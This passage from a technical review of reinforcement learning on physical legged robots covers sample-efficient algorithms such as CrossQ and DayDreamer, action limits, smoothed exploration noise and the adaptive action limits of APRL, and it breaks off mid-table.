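On the simulated Ant, CrossQ trained in 22 minutes, REDQ in 55 and DroQ in 70. Hiraoka and colleagues had found DroQ faster than REDQ. The order changed perhaps because newer graphics cards can run REDQ's ten small critics in parallel.

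Results from CrossQ also cast doubt on the idea that critic errors explain most of the failure at high replay ratios. CrossQ's estimates were often less accurate than REDQ's, yet it learned as fast or faster, and Bhatt and colleagues found no simple link between the size of the error and performance.

Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, found evidence for a different cause when they raised CrossQ's replay ratio to five updates per step. On one task, making a simulated dog stand, training became unstable. The critic's errors stayed fairly uniform, but its weights grew much faster than at one update per step.

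Growing weights slow down learning in a network with batch normalisation. If every weight in a normalised layer doubles, the layer's output doubles, and the normalisation cancels the change. The gradient, which the software uses to adjust each weight, halves. Each update therefore has less effect on what the network computes, and the network loses plasticity.

Palenicek and colleagues rescale the weights of the critic's first two layers to a fixed length after each update, which does not alter the critic's output. Across 25 tasks, their version with 5 updates per step was competitive with a leading method that used 10 updates and network resets. They also restored target networks because these made training more stable on some tasks. The method is attractive for robots because the policy can keep its ability to learn without the sudden collapse in performance that follows a reset, but all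 the tests were in simulation.

### Eight minutes of motion on the HoneyBadger

In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger and colleagues used CrossQ on a physical robot, the HoneyBadger, which weighs 12 kilograms and is 60 centimetres long. They also compared algorithms in simulation, running each one ten times. The simulated robot had to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second on flat ground, with random delays between command and movement. CrossQ produced a good gait after about one minute of training, while DroQ, the next best, needed nearly five times as long.

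According to Kinzel, the simulated robot fell 14 times on average with CrossQ and 32 times with DroQ. Kinzel suggests that CrossQ explores more moderately because its value estimates are more accurate without target networks. But CrossQ ran at 40 Hz and the other algorithms at 20 Hz. If both algorithms ran for the thesis's usual 50,000 steps, the robot moved for 21 minutes with CrossQ and 42 with DroQ, so it fell 0.7 to 0.8 times per minute with either one. CrossQ's advantage would then be that it finishes sooner. The higher control rate also improves CrossQ's smoothness score, because a joint moves less between actions that are closer together in time.

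The comparison between algorithms used direct joint targets. The team also tested a central pattern generator, named after the circuits of nerve cells in the spinal cord that give animals a rhythm for walking. The robot's version lifts and lowers each foot on a fixed schedule:

$$f(t) = \begin{cases} h\,(3t^2 - 2t^3) & \text{while the foot rises} \\ h\,(1 - 3t^2 + 2t^3) & \text{while it comes down} \end{cases}$$

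Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1 in each phase and $h$ is the maximum height of the foot, 15 centimetres in the paper. Halfway through the first phase, the foot is at half its maximum height. The slope of the curve is zero at both ends, so the foot lifts off and lands gently. The schedule alternates the legs in a trot.

At every step, the policy adds a limited forward, sideways and vertical offset to the position of each foot. Geometry then gives the joint angles for those positions, and the usual controller moves the motors. If the policy outputs zero, the robot trots on the spot, whereas with direct joint targets it stands still. Random exploration therefore varies a rhythm that already works, and the policy only has to learn to turn the trot into forward motion. However, the robot can't easily depart from the fixed rhythm.

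In simulation, this drawback appeared when the task was to run as fast as possible. The robot reached 1.5 metres per second with direct joint targets but fell several times in training. With the generator, it reached only about 0.75 metres per second but never fell. When the task was to follow random speeds in all directions, the robot learned well with the generator, but with joint targets it fell up to 30 times and hardly learned.

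A curriculum solved this problem in simulation. The robot first learned to walk backwards, the easiest direction for it, and practised a new direction once it reached 95% of the target speed in the current one. Bohlinger and colleagues did not use the curriculum on the physical robot because its speed estimates were too noisy to judge when it was ready for a new direction.

For walking in all directions, training on the physical robot ran for 50,000 steps (about 21 minutes of motion) instead of 20,000. The table shows the robot's best speed after training and how far it turned from its original heading.

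| Place and task | Method | Best speed | Turn from heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, forward | SAC, joint targets | 0.013 m/s | over 60° |
| Office, forward | CrossQ, joint targets | 0.85 m/s | 30–60° |
| Office, forward | CrossQ, pattern generator | 0.30 m/s | 10–30° |
| Outdoors, forward | CrossQ, joint targets | 0.25 m/s | 10–30° |
| Outdoors, forward | CrossQ, pattern generator | 0.33 m/s | under 10° |
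| Outdoors, all directions | CrossQ, joint targets | stood still | not measured |
| Outdoors, all directions | CrossQ, pattern generator | 0.25 m/s forward, 0.15 m/s sideways | over 60° |

In the fastest office session, the robot took small steps within the first three minutes and longer ones after four and a half, and its speed peaked after about twelve and a half minutes. Outdoors, on cobblestones, it was less than a third as fast with the same method. Kinzel attributes this to the higher friction, which made it harder to lift the feet. With the generator, which lifts the feet by default, the robot's speed was about the same in both places.

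The simulator poorly predicted how often episodes with the generator would end early. On hardware, safety stops at the joint limits repeatedly interrupted training. Kinzel attributes this partly to the foot height, which the thesis gives as 20 centimetres, plus up to 10 more from the policy. The robot fell six times in the session where it learned only to stand, compared with 43 times with the generator on the same task, so a low number of falls can mean that a robot has hardly tried to walk.

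These results are weak evidence about which method is best, because the table has only one session for each method in each place, so luck could account for some of the differences.

### Practising in a learned model

A robot can also get more from its data by learning to predict what its actions will do and practising on the predictions. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. It used the Dreamer algorithm, which learns a *world model*, a dynamics model that also predicts rewards.

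The world model first compresses the sensor readings into a short code. From the current code and an action, it predicts the next code and the reward. The policy then practises on thousands of predicted sequences at once, each 16 steps long, or 0.8 seconds of robot time. A critic estimates the rewards beyond that point. The training target for the critic combines both sources:

$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}\right)$$

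Here $v$ is the critic's own estimate, and $V$ equals it at the end of the sequence. The target uses one predicted reward before the critic's estimate if $\lambda$ is 0, and every predicted reward in the sequence if $\lambda$ is 1. Dreamer thus relies less on the critic's estimates than SAC does, but it depends on the accuracy of the world model. Policy updates during practice leave the world model unchanged, because otherwise training could make the predictions more optimistic instead of improving the policy.

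The A1 started on its back. It learned to roll over within five minutes and to stand about 20 minutes later, and after about an hour it walked by hopping on all four legs together. Because getting up was part of the task, nobody had to pick the robot up after a fall, though people still moved it when it reached the edge of the training area. Wu and colleagues then pushed it over repeatedly with a pole. Within ten minutes of further training, it could withstand light pushes and roll back onto its feet after hard ones.

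With SAC, the robot learned only to roll over, and the researchers had to free its legs when they locked. Each learning curve comes from a single run, and the comparison did not include REDQ or DroQ. *A Walk in the Park* reached a walking gait in 20 minutes with DroQ, but its robot did not have to learn to get up, so comparing the two times does not establish which approach is more efficient. Practice in a world model does not eliminate wear on the robot. Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of training on hardware may lead to repairs, and they filtered the motor commands to protect the motors.

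*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes DayDreamer as the first demonstration that robots could use Dreamer to learn to walk and handle objects entirely on physical hardware. In 2024, Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil reported that a robot learned to walk from three minutes of real-world data, using a dynamics model that was partly learned and partly built on known structure. Bohlinger and colleagues note that this work, like the other on-robot studies before theirs, covered only forward walking at a fixed speed.

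Recent research on legged robots also uses world models for purposes other than learning from scratch on hardware. *Robotic World Model* (2025) uses the learned model as a simulator for improving policies, and *Learning Task-Invariant Properties via Dreamer* (2026) uses Dreamer to transfer policies to four-legged robots. *Terrain-Grounded Imagination* (2026) uses a world model to train robots that perceive the terrain ahead. Like DayDreamer, *Beyond Domain Randomization* trains a policy in a model learned from a physical robot's own movements, but the policy already works before this training begins.

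## Fixed action limits and smoother exploration noise

The critic needs data from falls before it can recognise a dangerous movement, but the robot's designers already know that a legged robot whose joints stay close to their standing angles rarely falls. The simplest form of caution uses this knowledge and lets the policy request only small deviations from the standing pose. For a joint with standing angle $p$ and action limit $o$, every target satisfies

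$$p - o \le q^* \le p + o$$

Such limits make the search easier because they exclude most poses. Limiting each of twelve joints to a quarter of its range would shrink the set of poses the policy can request by a factor of $4^{12}$, or about 17 million. The limits also make random actions gentler. With a position gain of 20 and a limit of 0.4 radian on either side of the standing angle, the controller commands at most 8 newton-metres when a stationary joint is at its standing angle, and at most 16 when the joint is at one limit and its target is at the other. Both torques are below the 18-newton-metre peak of the HoneyBadger's motors.

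### A Walk in the Park

Later work on learning to walk without a simulator often builds on *A Walk in the Park*. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine used a Unitree A1 with three motors in each leg, which they controlled at 20 Hz. The policy could move the joint that swings a leg sideways by up to 0.2 radian from its standing angle, and the thigh and knee joints by up to 0.4 radian, or about 23 degrees.

The standing pose also affected safety. In the simulator, the thigh angle was 0.7 radians and the knee angle was −1.4. After early trials on the physical robot, the team changed these to 0.9 and −1.8, which reduced failures. If the thigh and shin are equally long, this deeper crouch lowers the hips by almost a fifth.

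When the robot was about to leave the training area, someone lifted it and turned it around. The software gave a reward of 0 while no foot touched the ground. After a fall, a separate policy from an earlier project put the robot back on its feet.

The team trained the robot four times on foam tiles. Each time it learned to walk within 20,000 steps, which amounted to about 17 minutes of data and took 20 minutes in total. It also learned on four other surfaces in about the same time. The table draws on the paper and the videos on the project page, *walk in the park*.

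| Surface | Difficulty | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Foam tiles | High friction | Edged forward after 5 min, took large steps after 10, kept its balance after 15 |
| Memory-foam mattress, 5 cm thick | Feet sink in and catch on the cover | Left its initial hollow after about 5 min, took large steps by 17 |
| Bark mulch, about 30 cm deep | Lower half of the legs sinks in | Learned to kick itself free within 10 min |
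| Lawn | Soft, with less friction | Moved forward within 4 min, walked by 18 |
| Hiking trail | Slight slope, roots and dips | Moved forward after the first updates, learned to cross a dip within a minute of reaching it |

With four repeats, the result on foam tiles is unlikely to be luck. The robot was slow, though. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith and colleagues later put its top speed in these experiments below 0.1 metres per second.

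In simulated tests with ten runs of each version, the robot made no progress without action limits. Adding them made training stable and allowed the robot to reach its target speed. Updating the networks after every step also worked better than waiting until the end of an episode.

The exact learning algorithm mattered less. SAC with 20 updates per step needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed, and REDQ needed about 5,000 fewer. SAC with dropout in its critics did about as well as REDQ, and SAC with layer normalisation did better still. Smith and colleagues conclude that several ways of stabilising the critic would have worked.

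Fast software was essential, however. The team's best version in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, could handle only 7.5 steps a second. A version that compiled 20 updates into a single operation ran 2,400 updates a second, so the 20 updates for each step took about 8 of the available 50 milliseconds.

### Why fixed limits cap the speed

An action limit shortens the robot's stride. If a foot is 25 centimetres below the hip and the leg swings 0.4 radian each way, the foot can push the body forward by only about 20 centimetres per step. To go faster, the robot has to step more often, which takes more force. But the limit also restricts force, so the leg pushes more weakly towards the end of each stride. When a joint is already 0.3 radian from its standing angle, the furthest target in that direction is only 0.1 radian away. With a position gain of 20, that gives 2 newton-metres, a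 quarter of what is available at the standing angle.

In *Grow Your Limits*, a Unitree Go1 with fixed action limits learned quickly but then levelled off, with a highest average speed of 0.44 metres per second over 80,000 steps. In simulation, the robot stopped improving at about 0.5 metres per second. Because the two speeds are so close, Smith and colleagues attribute the cap to the limits rather than to hardware problems. The A1's much lower speed is weaker evidence of a cap, because the A1 trained for a quarter as long and earned no extra reward for exceeding its target speed.

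The cap also depends on where the designers set the limit. Bohlinger and colleagues restricted joint targets to a fixed range too, and their robot reached 0.85 metres per second indoors. Designers have to choose the range before anyone knows what the best gait will need. A range that is too narrow slows the final gait, but widening it too much brings back the early falls.

One way to avoid this choice is to start with narrow action limits and widen them during training. *GPO* (Liao, Li et al., 2026) does this for four-legged and six-legged robots. It trains the policies with PPO in simulation and transfers them to physical robots without further training, so the physical robots avoid the falls that happen early in training.

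### Why independent noise makes a robot jitter

Even within narrow limits, exploration can shake a robot. Suppose the noise on a joint target has a standard deviation $\sigma$, and successive noise values have correlation $\rho$. The change in the noise from one step to the next then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ radian and independent draws ($\rho = 0$), the target typically shifts by 0.14 radian between steps, which are 50 milliseconds apart at 20 Hz. With a position gain of 20, each such shift changes the commanded torque by 2.8 newton-metres. Raising $\rho$ to 0.9 reduces the typical shift to 0.045 radian and the torque change to 0.9 newton-metres, but the noise still covers the same range over time.

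Independent noise also explores poorly because pushes in opposite directions cancel out. Over one second, or 20 draws, its average is typically $0.1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.022 radian. With a correlation of 0.9 between successive draws, the average is typically 0.074 radian, more than three times as large. The robot therefore leans or steps in one direction long enough to learn the effect.

Raising the control rate makes independent noise cancel out even more. At 40 Hz, its one-second average falls to 0.016 radian. Korenkevych, Mahmood and colleagues (2019) warn in *Autoregressive Policies for Continuous Control Deep Reinforcement Learning* that at high rates such noise can effectively lock a robot in place.

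The jitter can also break hardware. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a flexible robot neck moved by four tendons. They had to stop their first experiment with independent noise early because the rapid changes in force were damaging the tendons and would have broken them. Bohlinger and colleagues report that unfiltered noise on the HoneyBadger also made the speed estimate less accurate, which corrupted the reward.

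### Filters and interpolation

A *low-pass filter* lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. The simplest version mixes each new action $a_t$ with the previous filtered action:

$$\tilde{a}_t = \beta\,\tilde{a}_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,a_t$$

*Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026) uses this formula with $\beta = 0.8$ on a skid-steer loader, a compact construction vehicle. The learned controller could run on the physical machine without the filter but behaved better with it. At 20 Hz, the same filter would need five steps, or a quarter of a second, to carry out two-thirds of a sudden change in the target, which is a long time for a robot that has started to tip over. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) also warns that filters make a robot respond much less to disturbances and can spoil fast movements.

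A filter also removes some of the exploration. The table lists the standard deviations, in radians, that the formulas give for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radian at 20 Hz.

| Noise on the joint target | Noise at one step | Change between steps | Average over one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.022 |
| Independent, then filtered with β = 0.8 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
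| Correlation of 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.074 |

The filter gives the smoothest commands, but at any one step the robot explores only a third as far from the policy's average action. Correlated noise gives somewhat rougher commands but keeps the full range of exploration.

Filtering can also make learning harder because the filtered command depends on earlier actions, so the same action in the same state can have different results. In simulated tests for *A Walk in the Park*, a low-pass filter slowed learning for this reason. The physical robot may still have used one, since Bohlinger and colleagues cite the project as an example of low-pass filtering. Communication delays caused a similar problem for Raffin and colleagues, who reduced it by giving the policy the previous observation and action as inputs.

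The *One-Euro filter* adapts its smoothing to the speed of movement. It lets through changes up to a cutoff frequency

$$f_c = f_{\min} + b\,|\dot{x}|$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the speed at which the signal is changing and $b$ sets how strongly the cutoff responds to it. It smooths slow movements heavily, where jitter is most noticeable, and fast ones lightly, where delay does the most harm. On the HoneyBadger, the minimum cutoff was 2.5, compared with a fixed 0.4 for the low-pass filter. In simulation, Bohlinger and colleagues found that the robot earned the highest return without a filter and fell least with the low-pass filter, while the One-Euro filter came close to combining the two advantages. They used it for the 0.85-metre-per-second run. The cutoff rises with any fast change, however, so a large random jump gets less smoothing than a small one.

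*Interpolation* moves the target gradually between one decision and the next. If the Go1's software divides a jump of 0.14 radian evenly over the 25 intermediate targets in a step, each target differs from the last by less than 0.006 radian, and the torque changes by about 0.1 newton-metres at a time instead of 2.8. This adds a delay of about half a step, or 25 milliseconds. Interpolation removes the sudden jolt but leaves the back-and-forth movement from one step to the next, which may be why Smith and colleagues combined it with a low-pass filter.

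### Penalties on changing actions

Training can also make the policy itself smoother. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalise policies whose actions change sharply over time or between similar states. The part that concerns time is

$$\lambda\,\lVert \mu(s_{t+1}) - \mu(s_t) \rVert^2$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the policy's average action in state $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On a physical quadrotor drone, smoother control reduced power consumption by almost 80%.

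Too strong a penalty prevents the policy from making quick changes that the task requires. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found this when an agent had to produce precise patterns of actions. It instead penalises changes in the rate at which actions change, so steady movement is not penalised.

In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead raise the penalty gradually from zero to full strength. On the simulated Ant, SAC earned a return of 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with a constant full penalty and 4,251 with the gradual one. Both penalties made the actions much smoother, and the constant one had the larger effect. A policy that has to be smooth from the beginning may never find the movements that earn a high reward.

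This schedule suits a simulator better than a robot that learns on its own hardware, because it applies the least smoothing at the beginning, when exploration is most violent. A penalty on the average action also leaves the random noise unchanged, as Raffin and colleagues point out about the method of Mysore and colleagues. A penalty in the reward covers the noise, because it applies to the actions the robot carries out, but the policy can then reduce the penalty by exploring less.

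### Noise that depends on the state

Raffin and colleagues changed the source of the noise. In their method, *generalised state-dependent exploration* (gSDE), the robot takes the action

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \Theta\, z(s_t)$$

where $z(s_t)$ is the output of the policy network's last hidden layer and $\Theta$ is a table of random numbers. The software draws new numbers only every $n$ steps. Until then, the same state always leads to the same deviation, and as the robot's state changes gradually, so does the deviation. With $n = 1$, the noise is independent at every step.

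The interval $n$ balances smoothness against search. With a long interval, the robot tries too few variations in each episode. Raffin and colleagues tested SAC with several kinds of noise on simulated robots, for a million steps in each of ten runs. Their *continuity cost* is 0 if the action never changes and 100 if it jumps from one extreme to the other at every step. Two of the robots gave these results:

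| Noise | Ant: return | Ant: continuity cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: continuity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3,394 | 5.1 | 2,434 | 3.6 |
| Correlated (Ornstein–Uhlenbeck) | 2,849 | 2.3 | 2,200 | 2.1 |
| gSDE, new draw every 8 steps | 3,459 | 3.9 | 2,646 | 2.4 |
| gSDE, new draw every 64 steps | 3,160 | 3.5 | 2,476 | 2.0 |
| gSDE, new draw every episode | 3,044 | 2.6 | 2,503 | 1.8 |

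gSDE with a new random draw every 8 steps made training smoother without lowering the return. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, an older kind of correlated noise, was even smoother on both robots but led to lower returns.

On the physical neck, Raffin and colleagues trained one policy with gSDE and another with a 2 Hz low-pass filter, for two hours each. The two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 2.7 millimetres and 2.9 degrees for gSDE and 2.0 millimetres and 3.5 degrees for the filter. But the policy trained with the filter was almost twice as jittery, changing by 0.38 degrees per step compared with 0.20. This may be because the filter removed much of the jitter before it could affect the neck, so smoother actions would have earned little extra reward.

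Raffin and colleagues also used gSDE to train two other robots without a simulator or a filter. A radio-controlled car learned to drive round a track from camera images in less than 30 minutes. A four-legged robot with elastic joints learned to walk on a treadmill in about eight hours, spread over several days. The walking robot took far longer than the one in *A Walk in the Park*, but the robots and algorithms differ too much to show how the noise affected training time.

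### Correlated noise

Correlated noise can be as simple as a running mixture of old and new random numbers:

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The square root keeps the standard deviation of $x_t$ at 1, so the designer can adjust the smoothness without changing how far the robot explores. Korenkevych and colleagues extended the formula to mix in several earlier values, which gives smoother curves. They also included the recent states and actions in the policy's input, so the learning algorithm has access to the source of the smoothness, which a hidden filter would conceal. They report smoother and safer movement on physical robots.

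Recent work describes correlated noise by its *colour*, which specifies how its power falls with frequency $f$:

$$S(f) \propto f^{-\beta}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is 0 for white noise, which is independent at every step, 1 for pink noise, and 2 for red noise, which drifts slowly. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) compared noise colours in 12 simulated environments, four of them walking or running tasks. Moderately correlated noise, with $\beta$ between 0.5 and 1, gave the best average results, while red noise and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did worst. When a point moved randomly around a square, white noise kept it near the centre and red noise often left it stuck at the edges.

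The advantage was small. The best schedule raised $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.9 during training to match a trend the team had measured in the movements of four infants. This schedule beat white noise in only 56% of paired runs.

*Fade to... Red?* (López and Cruz, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about red noise and recommends it as the default. In 6,000 simulated training runs with a robot arm and a robot hand, learning was as efficient with red noise as with pink. Red noise also reduced jerk, which depends on how abruptly the commands change direction or speed, to 32% of its level with white noise, compared with 53% for pink noise.

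Short episodes may explain the disagreement. The arm and hand tasks lasted only 50 or 100 steps, so the noise had little time to leave the robot stuck at an extreme, and López and Cruz also removed the slowest drifts from the noise. Most of the gain in learning came from the task of moving the gripper to a target. On the harder task of picking up and placing a block, the robot learned more slowly with 15 of the 48 kinds of coloured noise they tried than with white noise. They suggest that slowly changing noise can hold the gripper open or closed for too long for the robot to discover a grasp.

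López and Cruz also tested gSDE, which learned less efficiently than white noise and was rougher than red noise. However, they drew its random numbers only once per episode. In experiments by Raffin and colleagues, that version earned lower returns than one that drew new numbers every 8 steps.

The noise colour at the end of training had no measurable effect on learning, but ending with red instead of white noise cut jerk by 40 to 50%. By then, SAC's actions have usually become less random, so the remaining noise affects the arm's motion more than the learning.

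A walking robot may need less correlation over time in its noise than an arm does, because a long push in one direction can tip it over. Both 2026 studies measured returns or task success and did not count falls. López and Cruz note that their results still need confirmation on a physical robot.

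## Action limits that grow with familiarity and shrink after surprise

A narrow fixed action limit caps a robot's speed, and a wide one leads to many falls early in training. *Grow Your Limits* (Smith et al.) avoids this tradeoff with Adaptive Policy Regularization (APRL), which starts with a narrow limit and widens it slightly at every step. If the robot moves very differently from what a learned dynamics model predicted, APRL narrows the limit again. The robot can then make large movements in familiar conditions but has to make smaller ones when something changes, such as when it steps from a hard floor onto a mattress.

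APRL builds on the learning algorithm from *A Walk in the Park*, which uses dropout and layer normalisation in the critic and updates the critic many times per step. APRL adds a penalty on large actions, a dynamics model and network resets.

### The penalty beyond the limit

APRL does not block large movements. The policy can still request any target within a joint's physical range, but training discourages targets beyond the limit. If $a_i$ is the requested deviation of joint $i$ from the standing pose and $\epsilon$ is the current limit, training changes the policy to maximise

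$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\left[\,Q(s,a)-\sigma\sum_i \max(0,\;|a_i|-\epsilon)\right], \qquad \sigma = 10$$

The states come from the replay buffer $D$ and the actions from the current policy. The first term favours actions with high critic values, as in SAC, although the formula omits SAC's entropy bonus. The second term subtracts 10 for each unit by which an action exceeds the limit.

Suppose −1 and 1 are a joint's physical limits and the action limit is 0.6. An action of 0.8 exceeds the action limit by 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 2.0. The policy will still learn to output 0.8 if the critic's estimate for 0.8 is at least 2.0 higher than for 0.6. If the policy outputs 0.8 for all twelve joints, the total penalty is 24.

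This is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the excess. Smith and colleagues found that it worked best, probably because a squared penalty is weak when the excess is small. With the same weight, a squared penalty would be only 0.4 for an excess of 0.2, and almost zero for a very small one. If the critic's value rises by 5 per unit of extra movement, a policy does best by exceeding the limit by 0.25 under the squared penalty, but by staying exactly at the limit under the L1 penalty. If the value rises by more than 10 per unit, the L1 penalty no longer keeps the policy from exceeding the limit.

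The penalty also affects random exploration, because the formula uses actions drawn from the policy and not just its average action. If the average action is at the limit and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, half the draws exceed the limit and the average penalty is 0.4 per joint. Training can lower this penalty by moving the average action inside the limit or reducing the noise.

### The dynamics model

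To judge how familiar a situation is, APRL trains a neural network $\hat f$ to predict the next state from the current state and action. Training minimises the squared error over the recorded data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[\left(\hat f(s,a)-s'\right)^2\right]$$

Formally, the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centred on $\hat f(s,a)$. Because the width is fixed, minimising the squared error maximises the probability of the recorded states, and a large error means the model assigned the observed state a low probability. However, the fixed width also prevents the model from representing that some movements are noisier than others.

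After each step, the software calculates the error of the latest prediction:

$$\Delta = \left(s_{t+1}-\hat f(s_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\Delta_M$, the step counts as a surprise. The sensor readings have different units, so without rescaling, whether a step reaches the threshold would depend almost entirely on errors in joint speed. A joint speed that is wrong by 1 radian per second adds 1 to the squared error, while a joint angle that is wrong by 0.05 radian adds only 0.0025.

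### Growth and cuts, step by step

The software keeps a counter $i$, which starts at zero, and a base limit $\epsilon_0$, which starts at the initial limit. At each step, it adds 1 to the counter and calculates the new limit:

$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{i}{N},\,1\right), \qquad \epsilon = \alpha\,\epsilon_{\text{end}} + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon_0$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{end}}$ is the final limit and $N$ is the number of steps that it takes to reach it. If the step was a surprise, the software then makes two changes:

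$$\epsilon_0 \leftarrow 0.9\,\epsilon, \qquad i \leftarrow 0$$

In an illustrative schedule, the limit grows from 0.2 to 1.0 over 10,000 steps, or about eight minutes at 20 Hz. Halfway through, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the limit is 0.6. One surprise at that point cuts the limit to 0.54. Ten surprises on consecutive steps, or half a second, cut it to $0.6 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.21, close to its starting value.

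Recovery is much slower. Before the surprise, the limit grew by 0.00008 per step. Afterwards it grows by only 0.000046, because the rise from 0.54 to 1.0 is spread over a new 10,000 steps. Regaining the lost 0.06 takes about 1,300 steps, or 65 seconds. Smith and colleagues describe the growth as a constant increment, but in their pseudocode the increment changes after every surprise.

In Smith and colleagues' pseudocode, the software then updates the critic as many times as the replay ratio specifies, and the dynamics model and the policy once each.

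When the counter times the replay ratio exceeds a set number of updates, the last lines of the pseudocode reinitialise the critic, the policy and the dynamics model to restore their plasticity, and reset the counter to zero.

Network resets and limit growth share a counter, so a surprise postpones the next network reset, and a network reset returns the limit to its base value. The new policy, which starts out clumsy, therefore has less freedom than the old one. In the example, the base value is 0.2 if there has been no surprise and 0.54 after the surprise at the halfway point.

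The new dynamics model may tighten the limit further if its first predictions are poor enough to count as surprises. Twenty surprises in one second cut the limit to 12% of its previous value. Poor first predictions can also tighten the limit at the start of training. The published pseudocode sets no minimum, so the limit can fall below its initial value.

### Reasons for the design

Smith and colleagues considered two simpler ways to enforce a limit, clipping every action that exceeds it or rescaling the policy's whole output to fit within it. They report that neither worked well, and in their simulated tests clipping led to more falls than the penalty did.

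The paper does not explain why clipping fails, but one problem is that different requests can produce the same movement. If the limit is 0.6, the robot moves the same way whether the policy requests 0.7 or 0.9. Training on that experience cannot favor one request over the other, so the policy's requests may drift far beyond the limit. When the limit widens, the robot suddenly makes movements it has never tried.

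Rescaling changes the size of the movement that each policy output represents. An output of 0.5 represents a movement of 0.1 when the limit is 0.2, and 0.5 when the limit is 1.0. A trained policy can fail if this scale changes abruptly, so *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes it gradually as a robot arm succeeds at its task. The scale shrinks instead of growing, and for vertical movements it falls to a tenth of its original size. The policy has already learned the task in simulation, and the smaller movements stop the physical gripper from pressing too hard.

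APRL puts its penalty in the policy's objective rather than in the reward. If the penalty were in the reward, the robot could raise its return by making small movements instead of walking. In simulation, a version with a standard squared penalty in the reward earned a high return without moving forward. Keeping the penalty out of the reward also means that the rewards in the replay buffer stay correct when the limit changes, because they don't depend on it. Like a fixed limit, the penalty also restrains the robot before its first fall.

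Smith and colleagues measured familiarity by prediction error rather than *model disagreement*, which compares the predictions of several dynamics models trained on the same data. Disagreement is usually high where the models have seen little data. But if a knee that has always worked suddenly freezes, the models may all wrongly predict that it will move, so disagreement stays low while prediction error jumps.

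APRL is also meant to encourage predictable gaits, but it does so only indirectly, since the policy's objective contains no reward for predictability. An erratic gait causes more surprises, which tighten the limit and increase the penalty on large movements.

Disagreement does have one advantage. The software can calculate it before the robot acts, whereas prediction error requires the result of the action.

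### A late warning and a slow response

If a foot slips, APRL registers the surprise one step later, after 50 milliseconds. The first dangerous movement has then already happened.

The policy takes even longer to respond. In the pseudocode, the policy update after a surprise still uses the old limit, and the new limit enters the policy's objective one step later. Even then, each update changes the policy only a little, so a policy that output 0.8 before the slip will probably output almost 0.8 just after it, although the limit has dropped from 0.6 to 0.54. Clipping would shorten the movement immediately. The penalty is therefore better suited to preventing repeated falls than to preventing the first one.

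The limit is also a single number $\epsilon$ for all the states in the replay buffer, so a surprise on a wet patch makes the policy more cautious on the dry floor as well. The robot learns to associate small steps with wet patches only if the critic learns this from the rewards.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) tested prediction error as a sign of change on a one-tenth-scale model car. Their world model predicted the next 15 steps, and the software raised an alarm when the error in the predicted observations or rewards was more than three standard deviations from its recent average. When they moved the policy from a simulator to the physical car, the observation error surged immediately. The reward dropped soon afterwards, as the car drove too close to the walls and crashed.

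Domberg and Schildbach's alarm starts further training but does not change the size of the actions. They also train only on data from after the change, whereas APRL's pseudocode keeps old and new data together. They acknowledge that a robot still has to make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it.

### Missed changes and false alarms

A harmful change can also escape notice. When the researchers put socks on the same car's rear wheels, it sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average observation error barely changed. The error in the predicted turning rate rose sharply, and Domberg and Schildbach suspect that averaging over all the sensor readings hid this increase.

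APRL also combines the errors across the whole state into one number. Squaring the errors should help because it gives more weight to a single large one, but many small errors can still hide a moderate change in one joint. A separate threshold for each reading would be more sensitive but would also cause more false alarms.

Randomness can look like novelty and cause false alarms. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, from *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from randomness and remains however much data the robot collects. The title refers to a known failure in which a program rewarded for encountering something unpredictable stops exploring and watches a television that shows random pictures.

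*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds a simple version of this problem in a 30-by-30 grid. In half of the grid, every visit to a cell produces a new random pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, so even unlimited training leaves a total squared error of 50. With a surprise threshold below 50, every visit to these cells would count as a surprise, while a threshold above 50 could miss real changes that add only a small error.

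In APRL, noise has the opposite effect from the noisy television, because it makes the robot timid. Loose gravel may move differently under every step, however long the robot has practised on it. If surprises come every $k$ steps, the illustrative schedule settles into a cycle in which the limit just before each cut is

$$\frac{p}{0.1+0.9\,p}, \qquad p=\frac{k}{10{,}000}$$

| Time between surprises at 20 Hz | Limit just before each cut |
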